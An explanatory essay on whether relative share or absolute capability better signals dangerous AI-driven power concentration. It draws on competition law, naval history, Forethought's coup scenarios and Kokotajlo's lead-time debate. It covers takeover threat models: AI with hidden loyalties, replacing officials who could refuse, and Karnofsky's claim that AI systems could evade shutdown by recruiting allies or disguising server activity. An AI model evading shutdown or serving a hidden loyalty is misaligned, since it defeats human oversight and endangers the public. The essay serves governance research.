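# Relative share and absolute capability as measures of when AI power becomes dangerous

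## The two measures and why a threshold must choose between them

Relative share and absolute capability are two ways to measure how much power a person, company or government holds through artificial intelligence (AI). Relative share is an actor's portion of a stated group's total AI capability, or of some input to that capability. A common choice of input is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, so a company with 60% of a country's AI compute has a large relative share. Absolute capability is what an actor can do with its AI, regardless of what its rivals have. A company whose AI could disable a country's military networks has a large absolute capability, even if five other companies could do the same.

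Both measures belong to a debate about the danger that the people who control advanced AI could use it to seize power or to escape the courts, elections and competitors that now restrain them. In rough outline, *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that AI systems could take over much of the work people now do, a few people could control the best of those systems, and everyone else could lose the bargaining power that came from being needed.

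Anyone who wants to act on this worry needs a threshold, which is a stated level of some measure at which somebody treats an actor's control of AI as dangerous, or at which a duty begins. Once that level is reached, a regulator could begin inspections, a legislature could require outside approval for certain uses of a model, a company's board could cut the number of staff with access to its strongest systems, and a foreign government could start building defences.

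Most thresholds still work if enforcement is somewhat delayed. An inspector who arrives a month after a factory exceeds its pollution limit still has her full authority. But an actor that has gained power over the government may be able to block enforcement. A threshold for this danger therefore has to be set some way below the point at which an actor has that power, and it has to use a measure that rises with the danger. A threshold set too low, however, burdens harmless firms and may hold back competitors who would have kept a leader in check.

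### Power over whom

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out its will despite resistance. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow from Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, over the resistance of others where there is any. Because Weber's definition uses a probability, power comes in degrees, and a threshold can be set at one of them. The probability also depends on who is resisting, so nobody can say how much power a company has without specifying whether it faces, for example, a customer, a competitor, a police force or an army.

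Power over others also differs from power to do things. Everyone can get better at building bridges or running warehouses at the same time. Power over others is the ability to make them do, or put up with, what they would otherwise refuse, and when one side gains it, another usually loses it. 80,000 Hours makes much the same distinction between the power "to get stuff done" and political power, and its argument moves from the first to the second. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Whoever directs an undertaking of that size has to persuade its workers that the work is at least acceptable, but with an AI workforce the undertaking could go ahead without them.

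80,000 Hours acknowledges that having very good AI does not by itself put anyone in charge of a parliament or an army. Its profile describes three ways AI might lead to that kind of power. Actors could use AI to take control of existing institutions, become rich enough to influence or bypass them, or erode other people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it.

The distinction between relative share and absolute capability doesn't match the distinction between power over others and power to do things. Power over others depends on what those others have, but relative share compares a holder of AI only with other holders. Resistance to a seizure of power would come largely from soldiers, judges, officials and voters, most of whom have little or no AI. A company could be one of ten equal AI developers, with a tenth of the total, and still be able to overpower a small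 country's civil service.

The absolute measure also involves a comparison. Whether a capability is sufficient to defeat a state depends on which state it is and what defences it has at a given date. The measure leaves out only the rivals' AI, and includes even that if the rivals would lend it to the state's defence.

### One leader, two alarms

Suppose we could count AI capability in units. Nobody can do this well, but the simplification makes the arithmetic clear. At first, all actors together hold 100 units, and the leader has half of them, or 50. Later, the total is 1,000 units, and the leader's share has fallen to 30%, or 300 units. One regulator has set an alarm at a 40% share, and another has set one at 100 units.

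| | Early date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Total capability | 100 units | 1,000 units |
| Leader's share | 50% | 30% |
| Leader's own capability | 50 units | 300 units |
| Everyone else together | 50 units | 700 units |
| Alarm at a 40% share | on | off |
| Alarm at 100 units | off | on |

The leader is now six times as capable as it was at the early date, but the first regulator stands down. The second regulator, who was not concerned then, now finds the leader at three times the limit.

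The month-to-month course of the change-over depends on how the total and the leader's share change. If the total grows by a constant percentage while the leader's share falls by equal steps, the leader passes 100 units when its share is about 43%. Its share drops below 40% a little later, when it has about 126 units. Between those two points the leader is above both thresholds, so an observer might think the two measures agree.

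The leader's capability is its share multiplied by the total, so converting a limit on one into a limit on the other requires knowing the total. A limit of 100 units is 100% of the total at the early date, 10% at the later one, and 1% if the total ever reaches 10,000. A 40% limit allows a company just under 40 units at the early date and just under 400 at the later one. While the total is constant, the choice of measure hardly matters, because a bigger share always means a bigger capability and the two limits can be set to coincide. Once the total grows, a single fixed number can keep the limit constant in only one of the two measures.

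The two thresholds also differ in how many actors can reach them at once. At most two actors can reach a threshold of 40% of the total, but if the total is 1,000 units, ten actors can reach a threshold of 100 units.

Which regulator is right depends on who would resist the leader. At the early date, the leader had 50 units and all the other holders of AI combined also had 50. At the later date, the others together have more than twice as many units as the leader, so the leader has become less dangerous if they would unite against it. It has become more dangerous if the resistance would come from a government whose defences fail at 100 units and the other holders would not intervene.

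A relative share also depends on the group it is measured against. A company with 60% of the compute in one country would have 30% of the world's if that country had half of the world's compute and the company had none abroad. Someone worried about that country's government would want to use the national share, while someone worried about world domination (a "decisive strategic advantage", in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term) would want to use the global one.

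### How competition law measures concentration

Governments have set thresholds on relative share in competition law for decades. They measure share within a market, which consists of the sellers of products that buyers regard as substitutes.

The European Union's best-known market-share figure for dominance is 50%. The Court of Justice gave it in 1991, in a case about AKZO, a maker of organic peroxides, chemicals used by the plastics industry. AKZO had held about half of that market from 1979 to 1982. The Court had said earlier that very large shares are evidence of a dominant position, except in exceptional circumstances, and it now ruled that 50% was large enough. The European Commission adopted new guidelines in September 2026 that keep this figure. According to Mondaq's *Adoption Of The Guidelines On Exclusionary Abuses Under Article 102 TFEU*, a share of 50% or more over time may in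 itself be evidence of dominance, while the Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%. It may still find dominance below 40% if, for example, customers depend on the firm or competitors lack the capacity to replace it.

Dominance is not itself illegal under European law. According to Dechert's *‘Abuse Of Dominance’ Guidelines Adopted* (2026), a law firm's account of the same document, a dominant firm may compete on the merits but has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. The European threshold is therefore the point at which a firm takes on a duty.

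American practice relies more on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which takes in every firm in the market and not only the largest. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight, so the index rises both when there are fewer firms and when their shares are less equal. Five equal firms give 2,000, and a single firm gives the maximum of 10,000.

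Under the US Department of Justice's current *Guideline 1*, American agencies presume a merger illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. In the market just described, a merger of the two smallest firms would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points and so fall under the presumption, which the companies could try to rebut.

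These thresholds are judgements. The 1,800 figure dates from 1982; the agencies raised their thresholds in 2010 and returned to the older ones in 2023. The 30% figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court decision. The 2023 guidelines remained in use after a change of government. Axinn's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission under the second Trump administration, told his staff to keep using them, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as current.

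### Why a market share does not measure coercion

Parts of the AI industry far exceed all these thresholds. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips, by value, at 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced semiconductors at around 90%. Nvidia's share alone would contribute 6,889 points to the index. Yet these figures don't show whether either company could coerce a government.

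Market shares are used to indicate a firm's power over prices. An OECD paper on the European presumptions defends using them on the ground that large increases in share through mergers correlate strongly with higher prices afterwards. The American test is similar. Stephanie Greco of the Justice Department's antitrust division said it will act where a merger is likely to raise prices or degrade quality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026). Shares are only a rough guide even to power over prices. Nilausen and Li (2025) argue in *The market share/dominance fallacy* that market shares alone do not indicate whether a firm can act independently of its competitors and customers, partly because products outside the market the authorities define can also restrain the firm.

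The index is even less suited to measuring the risk of coercion, because it ignores absolute capability. Multiplying every firm's capability by ten leaves it unchanged. Suppose that the 100 units in the earlier example belong to three developers with 50, 30 and 20, and that the later 1,000 belong to four with 300, 250, 250 and 200. The index falls from 3,800 to 2,550, which a competition authority would ordinarily welcome, but the number of developers above the 100-unit line rises from none to four.

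Market share also leaves the government out of the denominator. A government appears in a market only as a buyer, if at all, and its courts, police and armed forces have no market share. In late 1979, AKZO threatened to sell flour additives below cost unless ECS, a much smaller British firm that depended on that business, stopped selling peroxides to plastics makers. AKZO could cover its losses in flour additives with its profits in plastics, and ECS had no similar way to cover its own. This was power over others in Weber's sense. But ECS went to the High Court in London, the Commission later took up the matter, and AKZO had to defend itself before judges even though it held half the market. A firm can dominate a market and still be small compared with a large state. By 80,000 Hours' count, no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

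A low reading is no more reason for comfort than a high one is for alarm. Three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs. If they split two-thirds evenly and many small firms had the rest, the index would be about 1,500, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The American presumption also applies only to mergers, so a developer that pulls ahead by building better systems, without buying other companies, never triggers it, however large its lead.

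One part of competition law, its treatment of dependence, does carry over. A government that runs its tax office, hospitals and intelligence analysis on one company's models is exposed to that company even if the company has only a fifth of the market, while a government with its own data centres and models may have little to fear from a firm with three-fifths. Stead and Hobbs warn of this kind of leverage when they write that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure could use it to "dictate terms" and resist governance. A large share makes such dependence more likely because there are fewer alternative suppliers, but assessing how dependent a government is requires looking at what it could do if the supplier cut it off.

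80,000 Hours tells a fictional story in which a merger would clearly exceed the familiar threshold, but the threshold doesn't help stop it. In 2032, two AI developers, Apex and Paradox, want to merge into a company with 60% of the compute behind American AI systems, twice the 30% threshold in the American merger guidelines. The president proposes to block the deal. By then, AI companies bring in most federal tax revenue, and a council of officials and executives, which runs on Apex's systems, directs the country's AI development. The council's economic models predict collapse and defeat by China if the merger does not go through, and the president's proposal quietly fails.

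## Danger measured as a share or lead over rivals

In that story, the merged company would have more compute than all other American AI developers combined. An antitrust lawyer would worry about the effect on prices, but many people who write about AI and power worry that no other holder of AI, or alliance of them, could stop the company if it tried to take over.

Proponents of relative measures argue that anyone trying to seize a country, or the world, has to overcome the people who resist. If the attempt relies on AI, for instance to break into military networks or to plan a long campaign against the courts, the people best placed to resist are those with AI of similar quality, because they can detect the break-in, repair the networks and plan a countermove. As long as several actors have comparable means, an attempt by any one of them will probably fail, and that prospect will deter most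 of them from trying. On this view, danger begins when one actor's means far exceed everyone else's, so a threshold should measure the size of that lead.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that resistance comes mainly from other holders of AI rather than from soldiers, judges and voters. The phrase "far exceed" is also vague without a number and a stated comparison, because a leader can exceed its strongest rival and still be weaker than two rivals acting together.

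### Decisive strategic advantage

The extreme case is what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a relative measure in practice, because what an actor needs to dominate everyone else depends on what they have, though the definition doesn't specify a percentage share or a lead in months.

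Bostrom separates having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, includes willingness in the definition. An actor must have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues developing. One of pimpale's examples is an engineered disease that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few. Because a terrorist group might use the disease and a democracy would not, it could give a decisive advantage only to the terrorist group.

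Considering an actor's willingness to use an advantage makes sense for predicting what will happen, but Bostrom's version, which leaves willingness out, is a better basis for a threshold. Willingness can change in an afternoon, for example when a company's board replaces its chief executive. A regulator who waited for evidence of it would usually be late.

### How concentration removes the check

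Seizing one country takes much less power than dominating the world. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect AI eventually to surpass top human experts in capabilities that could enable a coup, such as cyber offence and strategic planning. They argue that if everyone had such AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. They worry about exclusive access, where only one person or small group can use the strongest capabilities.

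Exclusive access could arise if fewer projects remain at the frontier. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held first place on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Forethought thinks the number of leading projects will probably shrink. Training costs are rising, and Forethought cites an estimate that the largest single training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. AI development also resembles a natural monopoly, since building a model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. A project whose AI can do AI research might speed up its own progress and leave competitors behind. A government might merge the projects for security, which could give the merged project a lead of many years. A leading project could also extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

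The number of people inside each project with access to its models could fall too. In 2025, employees of AI companies could use versions with few safety restrictions, and the public got more restricted versions some months later. Companies will probably tighten access as models become more dangerous, but a chief executive could demand an exemption, as could a head of state on grounds of national security. Once AI systems do the research, human researchers would no longer need access to the models.

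A single national project would have no competitors for customers, so it would have less reason to share its best systems. When several projects have similar abilities, one company's AI can also monitor another's in the places where a hidden loyalty would do the most damage. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would know enough to check its systems, and its own audits would rely on AI that might have the same hidden loyalty.

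These are forecasts, and they don't all support the relative view equally. High training costs remove small developers from the race but don't by themselves widen the gap between the large ones that remain, whereas self-accelerating research would. The leaderboard record is weaker evidence, since a company that always comes fourth by a narrow margin could restrain the leader almost as well as the company in second place.

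But Forethought also sees a serious risk that an executive or a senior official could seize power even if several companies are equally capable, for example because the army's AI systems obey one person. Equality between companies offers little protection in that case, because the other companies are outside the chain of command.

### Share, ratio and lead time

A leader with 40 units of capability out of 100 has a 40% share however the other 60 are divided. If two rivals have 30 each, the leader has a third more than its nearest rival. If twelve rivals have 5 each, it has eight times as much. The share is the better guide to danger if all the rivals would unite against the leader, and the ratio to the nearest rival is the better guide if each would have to face it alone.

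Lead time is how long the nearest rival needs to reach what the leader can do now. To convert it into a ratio, suppose that capability doubles every D months. A leader that starts with C₀ has, after t months,

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/D)

If the runner-up follows the same path L months behind, it has today what the leader had L months ago, which is C₀ × 2^((t−L)/D). Dividing the leader's capability by the runner-up's gives

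ratio = 2^(L/D)

If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead gives a ratio of 2¹ = 2. With monthly doubling, the same lead spans four doublings, and the ratio is 2⁴ = 16. The table below uses a four-month lead and four rivals, all equally far behind the leader.

| Doubling time | Leader's ratio to each rival | Leader's share of the total | Leader's ratio to all four rivals together |
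|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 24% | 0.3 |
| 4 months | 2 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 2 months | 4 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 month | 16 | 80% | 4 |

By working together, the four rivals could comfortably outmatch the leader at a doubling time of a year but not at a doubling time of a month, even though they are no further behind in time. A fixed limit on lead time therefore allows a larger ratio between the leader and the runner-up as progress speeds up. To keep that ratio at 2 or below, a regulator could allow a lead of a year in the first row, but only a month in the last.

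The formula assumes that the leader and the runner-up progress at the same steady pace. If the pace changes, one can instead count how many times the leader's capability doubled during its lead. Three doublings make the leader eight times as capable as the runner-up, whether they took three months or three years. But this doesn't make the leader eight times as likely to win. Converting resources into chances of winning requires another formula, called a contest success function.

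Governments and the public can lag behind a developer, just as its competitors can. Forethought notes that companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. If capability doubles every month and a government has only the released version, a four-month delay leaves it behind the developer by a factor of 16, even if five other companies are level with that developer.

### Whether a modest lead would be enough

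Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead of a few months to three years could be enough for one project to gain such an advantage. He was answering people who thought that only a sudden jump in capability could put one project far enough ahead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and others inferred that competitors would always be close behind the leader and would join forces against it. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast and still put the chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

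He started from the great powers of the industrial age. On several occasions in the past 300 years, he claimed, one state could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete about a decade later. Using Elo ratings, which compare the strength of chess players, he guessed that Germany in 1939 would have stood about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. At that gap, the stronger side wins about 90% of the time. If technology moves ten times faster, 30 years of progress take three years, and if it moves 100 times faster, they take less than four months.

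Leads of that length are common. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still made its first bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo added a simple model of how a lead could grow even while the rest of the world invents more in total. Every project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the leader's advantage grows. He didn't expect leaks to prevent this, because spies would not become 10 to 100 times as effective. He also didn't expect a shortage of money to force the leader to sell its secrets, because companies such as DeepMind had gone years without a profit.

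Readers objected to the historical comparison. One pointed out that Germany in 1939 needed more fuel and steel than the Europe of 1910 could have supplied, so its tanks would have advanced only until they ran out of fuel. The same reader brought up the American invasion of Afghanistan, which ended in political defeat even though the United States was overwhelmingly stronger and most of the serious weapons in the country dated from a war that had ended in 1989. A side with a long technological lead may win battles without gaining control of a country.

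Christiano's main objection was that a project that kept its technology to itself would fall behind. Most projects rely heavily on other people's private technology, which they pay for with the income from their own. A project that didn't sell its technology would have less money for compute and for its competitors' inventions. Hoarding might work for a laboratory whose products are worth little, but once AI is very valuable, the projects that trade should progress much faster. Kokotajlo thought that investors, a parent company or a government could support a project for the five years or so that mattered. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who joined the discussion, suggested that a company could also sell access to its AI without revealing how it works. Leading AI companies already do this, so a project can keep its technology secret and still earn money more easily than Christiano's objection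 implies.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, thought that if progress were slower, competitors would have time to catch up, and a commercial developer would probably license copies of its AI for various uses.

There was less disagreement about states. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead technologically and easily win a war, and that this could happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerated. A company starts from a much smaller base. Another critic estimated that a project with a budget of a billion dollars a year was about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the whole. The great powers in the 30-year comparison began only a few doublings away. AI companies have grown a great deal since 2019, and each time one doubles relative to the world economy, it has one fewer doubling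 to go.

The essay's most damaging flaw, which its author found a few months after writing it, is the assumption that a lead measured in years would survive a general speed-up. If the leader has 300 secret ideas and its nearest rival gains 100 ideas a year, the rival needs three years to catch up. If progress then becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and catches up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a speed-up would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

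How much of the lead survives depends on where the leader's progress comes from. He compared the two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which stands for public research, the gap in time shrinks. Even allowing for this, he guessed that a company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of all strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. This threshold measures a company's share of new research, which it could reach while selling only a small part of the world's AI.

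### Thresholds in the history of great powers

States have compared their strength in this way for centuries. In 1889, Britain adopted the two-power standard, which required the Royal Navy to have at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, then France's and Russia's. If those two had 20 and 15 battleships, Britain would need at least 35. That is 1.75 times the runner-up's fleet and half of the three navies' total.

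Britain measured its navy against two rivals combined because it feared an alliance between France and Russia. By 1912 it was on good terms with both and thought it might have to fight Germany instead, so it changed its threshold to 60% more modern battleships than Germany had.

Counting battleships also works only while one battleship is roughly as good as another. HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. But every country with enough shipyards and steelworks could build the new type, and the race more or less started again. Industrial capacity gave a more lasting advantage than design. If AI follows that pattern, a leaked algorithm will help a rival with large data centres catch up quickly but do little for one without them.

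The relative view also predicts that rivals will resist a leader who gets too strong. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) report that the great powers systematically allied against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, meaning dominance over the other states, but not against leading land powers that were weaker than this. The other states apparently tolerated a leading power until it came close to dominating them.

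The record is different at sea. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied whether states allied against the leading global power over the last five centuries of European and maritime history. When power in the global maritime system was more concentrated, states formed fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader, and more frequent and larger alliances with it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

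Even a coalition that forms may lose. The history essay *Collections* (2023) describes how Greek states allied in turn against Athens, Sparta, Thebes and finally Macedon, which defeated them. Rome defeated two, arguably three, large coalitions on its way to hegemony, the first in the Third Samnite War.

Like a sea power, an AI developer wants customers. Governments and companies that rent their AI from the leader may side with it for commercial reasons. This may mean that the leader is less of a threat, or it may mean that nobody is preparing to resist it, in which case a given share would be more dangerous than the record of European land wars suggests.

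### Who counts as a rival, and what to count

Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. If he is right, a measure of the firm's lead over its rivals should count the state as a rival, even if the state owns no AI. But the firm could gain control of the government without fighting it, by using AI to get an edge in lobbying and political campaigns.

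Deciding who counts as one actor is just as difficult. The rest of humanity literally has a decisive strategic advantage over any single person, but this worries nobody because the rest of humanity doesn't act together. Several companies that secretly coordinate might count as one actor. A company whose engineers would refuse an illegal order is less of a single actor than one whose chief executive alone controls all its AI, but a measure that counts only companies treats them the same if each has 20% of the total.

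A company's share or lead also depends on what is measured. Different companies may lead in compute, research output, revenue and autonomous weapons, and the importance of each can change. Christiano considered a case in which AI research capacity suddenly became far more valuable than other resources, so that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources then had 90%. He thought this fairly unlikely, but a threshold based on the old measure of resources would give no warning of it. Some forms of AI are also useful only in combination with something else. An AI that was good at choosing nuclear targets would be very valuable to a country with a large nuclear arsenal but of little value to most of the companies able to build it.

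A lead in AI also doesn't immediately produce a lead in weapons. The criticisms pimpale collects include that a new weapon may need physical experiments and large amounts of power, that an army may struggle to integrate it, and that the victim may still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The leader's secrets could leak in the meantime. Rivals who expected the leader to gain a decisive advantage would also have a strong incentive to attack its project first, and AI development is currently quite vulnerable to sabotage. An official threshold on lead time might help them decide when to attack if the measurements were public.

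Another problem with measuring danger by share is that the technology may be weak. A company with 95% of the world's chess programs threatens no government. A more serious example is the early nuclear age. As pimpale recounts, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. Several hawks, including senior officers, called for a preventive war, but the idea went no further than a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled at the expected number of deaths.

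In the first years, such a war might have failed anyway. The United States had only a few bombs, and the Soviet Union had recovered from the German invasion of 1941, in which it lost a large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing. Between 1946 and 1956, the American share of the world's atomic bombs fell from 100%, but the American stockpile grew from about ten bombs to thousands.

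## Danger measured as the power to defeat states or override institutions

People who measure danger by absolute capability would have watched the size of that stockpile and not the American share of the world's bombs. For AI, their argument has three premises:

1. The harm to prevent is somebody defeating a state or overriding its institutions.
2. Some level of AI capability is enough to do that.
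3. Anyone who reaches that level is dangerous, however many others reach it too.

If all three are true, a regulator should find that level, set a threshold somewhat below it to allow for slow enforcement, and ignore shares and leads.

The premise about harm is fairly uncontroversial, although it leaves out a company that uses its wealth to get most of what it wants legally. It is also hard to deny that some level of capability is enough, since a country would have little chance against an opponent whose weapons were a century ahead of its own, but finding that level is much harder. The main dispute is over whether the number of other holders matters. Forethought thinks it does, because holders of equal AI could keep each other in check. Defenders of the absolute view can reply that a coup may be over in a night, before another company has decided how to respond, and that a company has no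 duty to defend a government by force and perhaps no legal right to.

Defeating a state means beating its armed forces or disarming them. Overriding its institutions means making its courts, elections and officials ineffective, along with soldiers' refusals to obey orders, while the state continues to exist. A foreign enemy would normally try to defeat the state, while a president, who already commands the army, would try to override its institutions. The head of an AI company could attempt either.

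### What each capability is good for

Coup-enabling capabilities are AI abilities that would help someone seize a state. Forethought's list of them assumes AI that surpasses top human experts, with millions or billions of copies running by 2030. Most of the abilities are more useful either for defeating states or for overriding institutions, though the list doesn't sort them that way.

| Capability | Use against a state's forces | Use against its institutions |
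|---|---|---|
| Weapons development | Design a private force, such as swarms of small drones | Little direct use |
| Control of military systems | Fight without human soldiers | Remove the soldiers who might refuse an illegal order |
| Cyber offence | Disable or take over autonomous weapons | Send false messages that make a coup look already won |
| Strategic planning | Choose when and where to strike | Find legal loopholes and dismantle checks while keeping deniability |
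| Persuasion | Talk officers out of intervening | Win large majorities and spread targeted disinformation |
| Public administration | Little direct use | Replace officials who might object, and enforce laws selectively against opponents |

Most of the military routes to power that Forethought describes turn the state's own weapons against it. The armed forces' AI may obey a single leader, have a hidden loyalty to someone at the company that built it, or be hacked. All of these routes require the armed forces to have deployed AI weapons widely, but none requires winning an ordinary battle.

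Someone could also build a private force in secret. Today this takes many people a long time, and a government would notice. Forethought expects that one project's AI could eventually contribute more thinking to weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. It also expects that automated factories would have no workers who might report what they made. In one of its scenarios, a government tries to break up a company that has raised trillions of dollars and built a large stock of factories and robots. The chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital.

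The hacking route supports the absolute view less than it seems to. Forethought assumes an attacker with much stronger cyber capabilities than everyone else, and that assumption is probably necessary, because defenders with similar AI could find and fix the same flaws first. But a leader whose army's robots obey him personally doesn't need that kind of lead.

### How few soldiers a coup has needed

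Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A battalion has a few hundred to a thousand soldiers, so a few battalions are a tiny part of most armies. If the same is true of AI, an actor becomes dangerous long before it could beat a whole army, and a military could create the risk by automating only a fraction of its forces.

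The condition about other forces is important because a few battalions couldn't have beaten the rest of the army. They needed the rest to stay out of it, and coup plotters often achieve this by making their success look inevitable. By Forethought's count, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers there being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too.

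A company with a few thousand drones would find it harder than a popular general would to persuade such an army to stand aside. A few battalions may therefore be enough if the army is divided or indifferent, but far too few if it is united. AI could make even a united army easier to paralyse. If most officers took advice from the same AI system, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the coup had broad support.

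Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A defence ministry could turn this into an absolute limit by capping the number of systems under one commander. But to set the cap, it would have to work out how many systems are enough for a coup, which depends on what the rest of the army would do.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs people who will count the votes wrongly, arrest his opponents and ignore the courts, but he doesn't need to defeat the army. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* lists the people whose cooperation power-seekers have needed in the past, including employees, soldiers, bureaucrats, judges and intelligence officers. Any of them could object, but a power-seeker who used AI to do their jobs would no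 longer need their cooperation.

The power to override institutions is the best case for measuring danger by absolute capability. If an AI system can do a soldier's or a tax inspector's job well enough, a ruler no longer needs the soldier or the inspector, and their refusal no longer stops him. This is true however many companies sell equally good systems, and the ruler could buy from the company in fifth place. Competition between suppliers would protect the country only if some of them built systems that refuse illegal orders and the government had to use those.

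Good enough AI poses this danger only if someone also puts it into those jobs. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president replaces staff throughout the executive branch with AI that puts his directives first. Officials resign and the media protest, but he pressures the judges into letting him continue. Judges in another country might stop him. A threshold for this kind of danger should therefore consider which jobs AI does as well as how capable it is. It could measure, for example, how much of the police force's or the electoral commission's work is done by AI that follows one person's orders.

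A leader can also weaken institutions without replacing anyone. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let them do so, including against political opponents. A government that could fund itself with taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered.

### Arguments first made about AI acting alone

Some of the best-known arguments for absolute thresholds are about AI systems that pursue their own goals with no human in charge, but parts of these arguments apply equally well to a person who controls AI systems.

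Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, objected that discussions of AI risk concentrated on superintelligence and on complete world domination, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala argued that an AI could do terrible damage with much less. He called this lower level a major strategic advantage, meaning technology and other advantages great enough to threaten a global catastrophe. He defined a catastrophe as anything that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people.

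An AI could reach this level by being very good at one crucial thing, such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation, and mediocre at everything else. A person controlling such an AI could also reach it, since they could supply whatever general intelligence the system lacked. Sotala notes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a world war with only ordinary human intelligence.

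His reasoning about timing also applies to people. If several AI systems are each preparing to take over, each has a reason to act early, even with a slim chance of success, because waiting gives the others time to act first. Generals or company heads who feared one another might reach the same conclusion.

But an actor can have a major strategic advantage without having power over a state. Someone who can start a pandemic can kill millions of people without being able to make a single government office obey. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, similarly warns that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction or the threat of it. Blackmail could turn the power to destroy into power over a government, but only if the government believes the threat and expects the blackmailer to stop after it gives in. A threshold at Sotala's level is sensible for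 preventing mass death, but as a threshold for seizures of power it would include many actors who could never govern.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity. He thought they could do this even if they were no smarter than people, because there could be so many of them.

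Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. If training takes 300 million times as much as running one copy for a year, the model's owner can then use the same computers to run 300 million copies for a year. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assuming that AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036, Karnofsky estimated that its creator could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same chips, and their number might reach billions.

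The same arithmetic applies if the copies work for a chief executive, who would need to defeat only one state. But the copies would have to obey him, and Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on that. If the company had trained its AI to refuse to help with a coup, the executive would first have to get that training changed, and he would want to hide the change from his engineers.

Karnofsky also argued that people couldn't just switch off the servers, because the AI systems would find property safe from shutdown, for instance by recruiting human allies or by making a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. An AI company's chief executive already has data centres, staff and lawyers and doesn't need to hide them, but the police would know where to find him.

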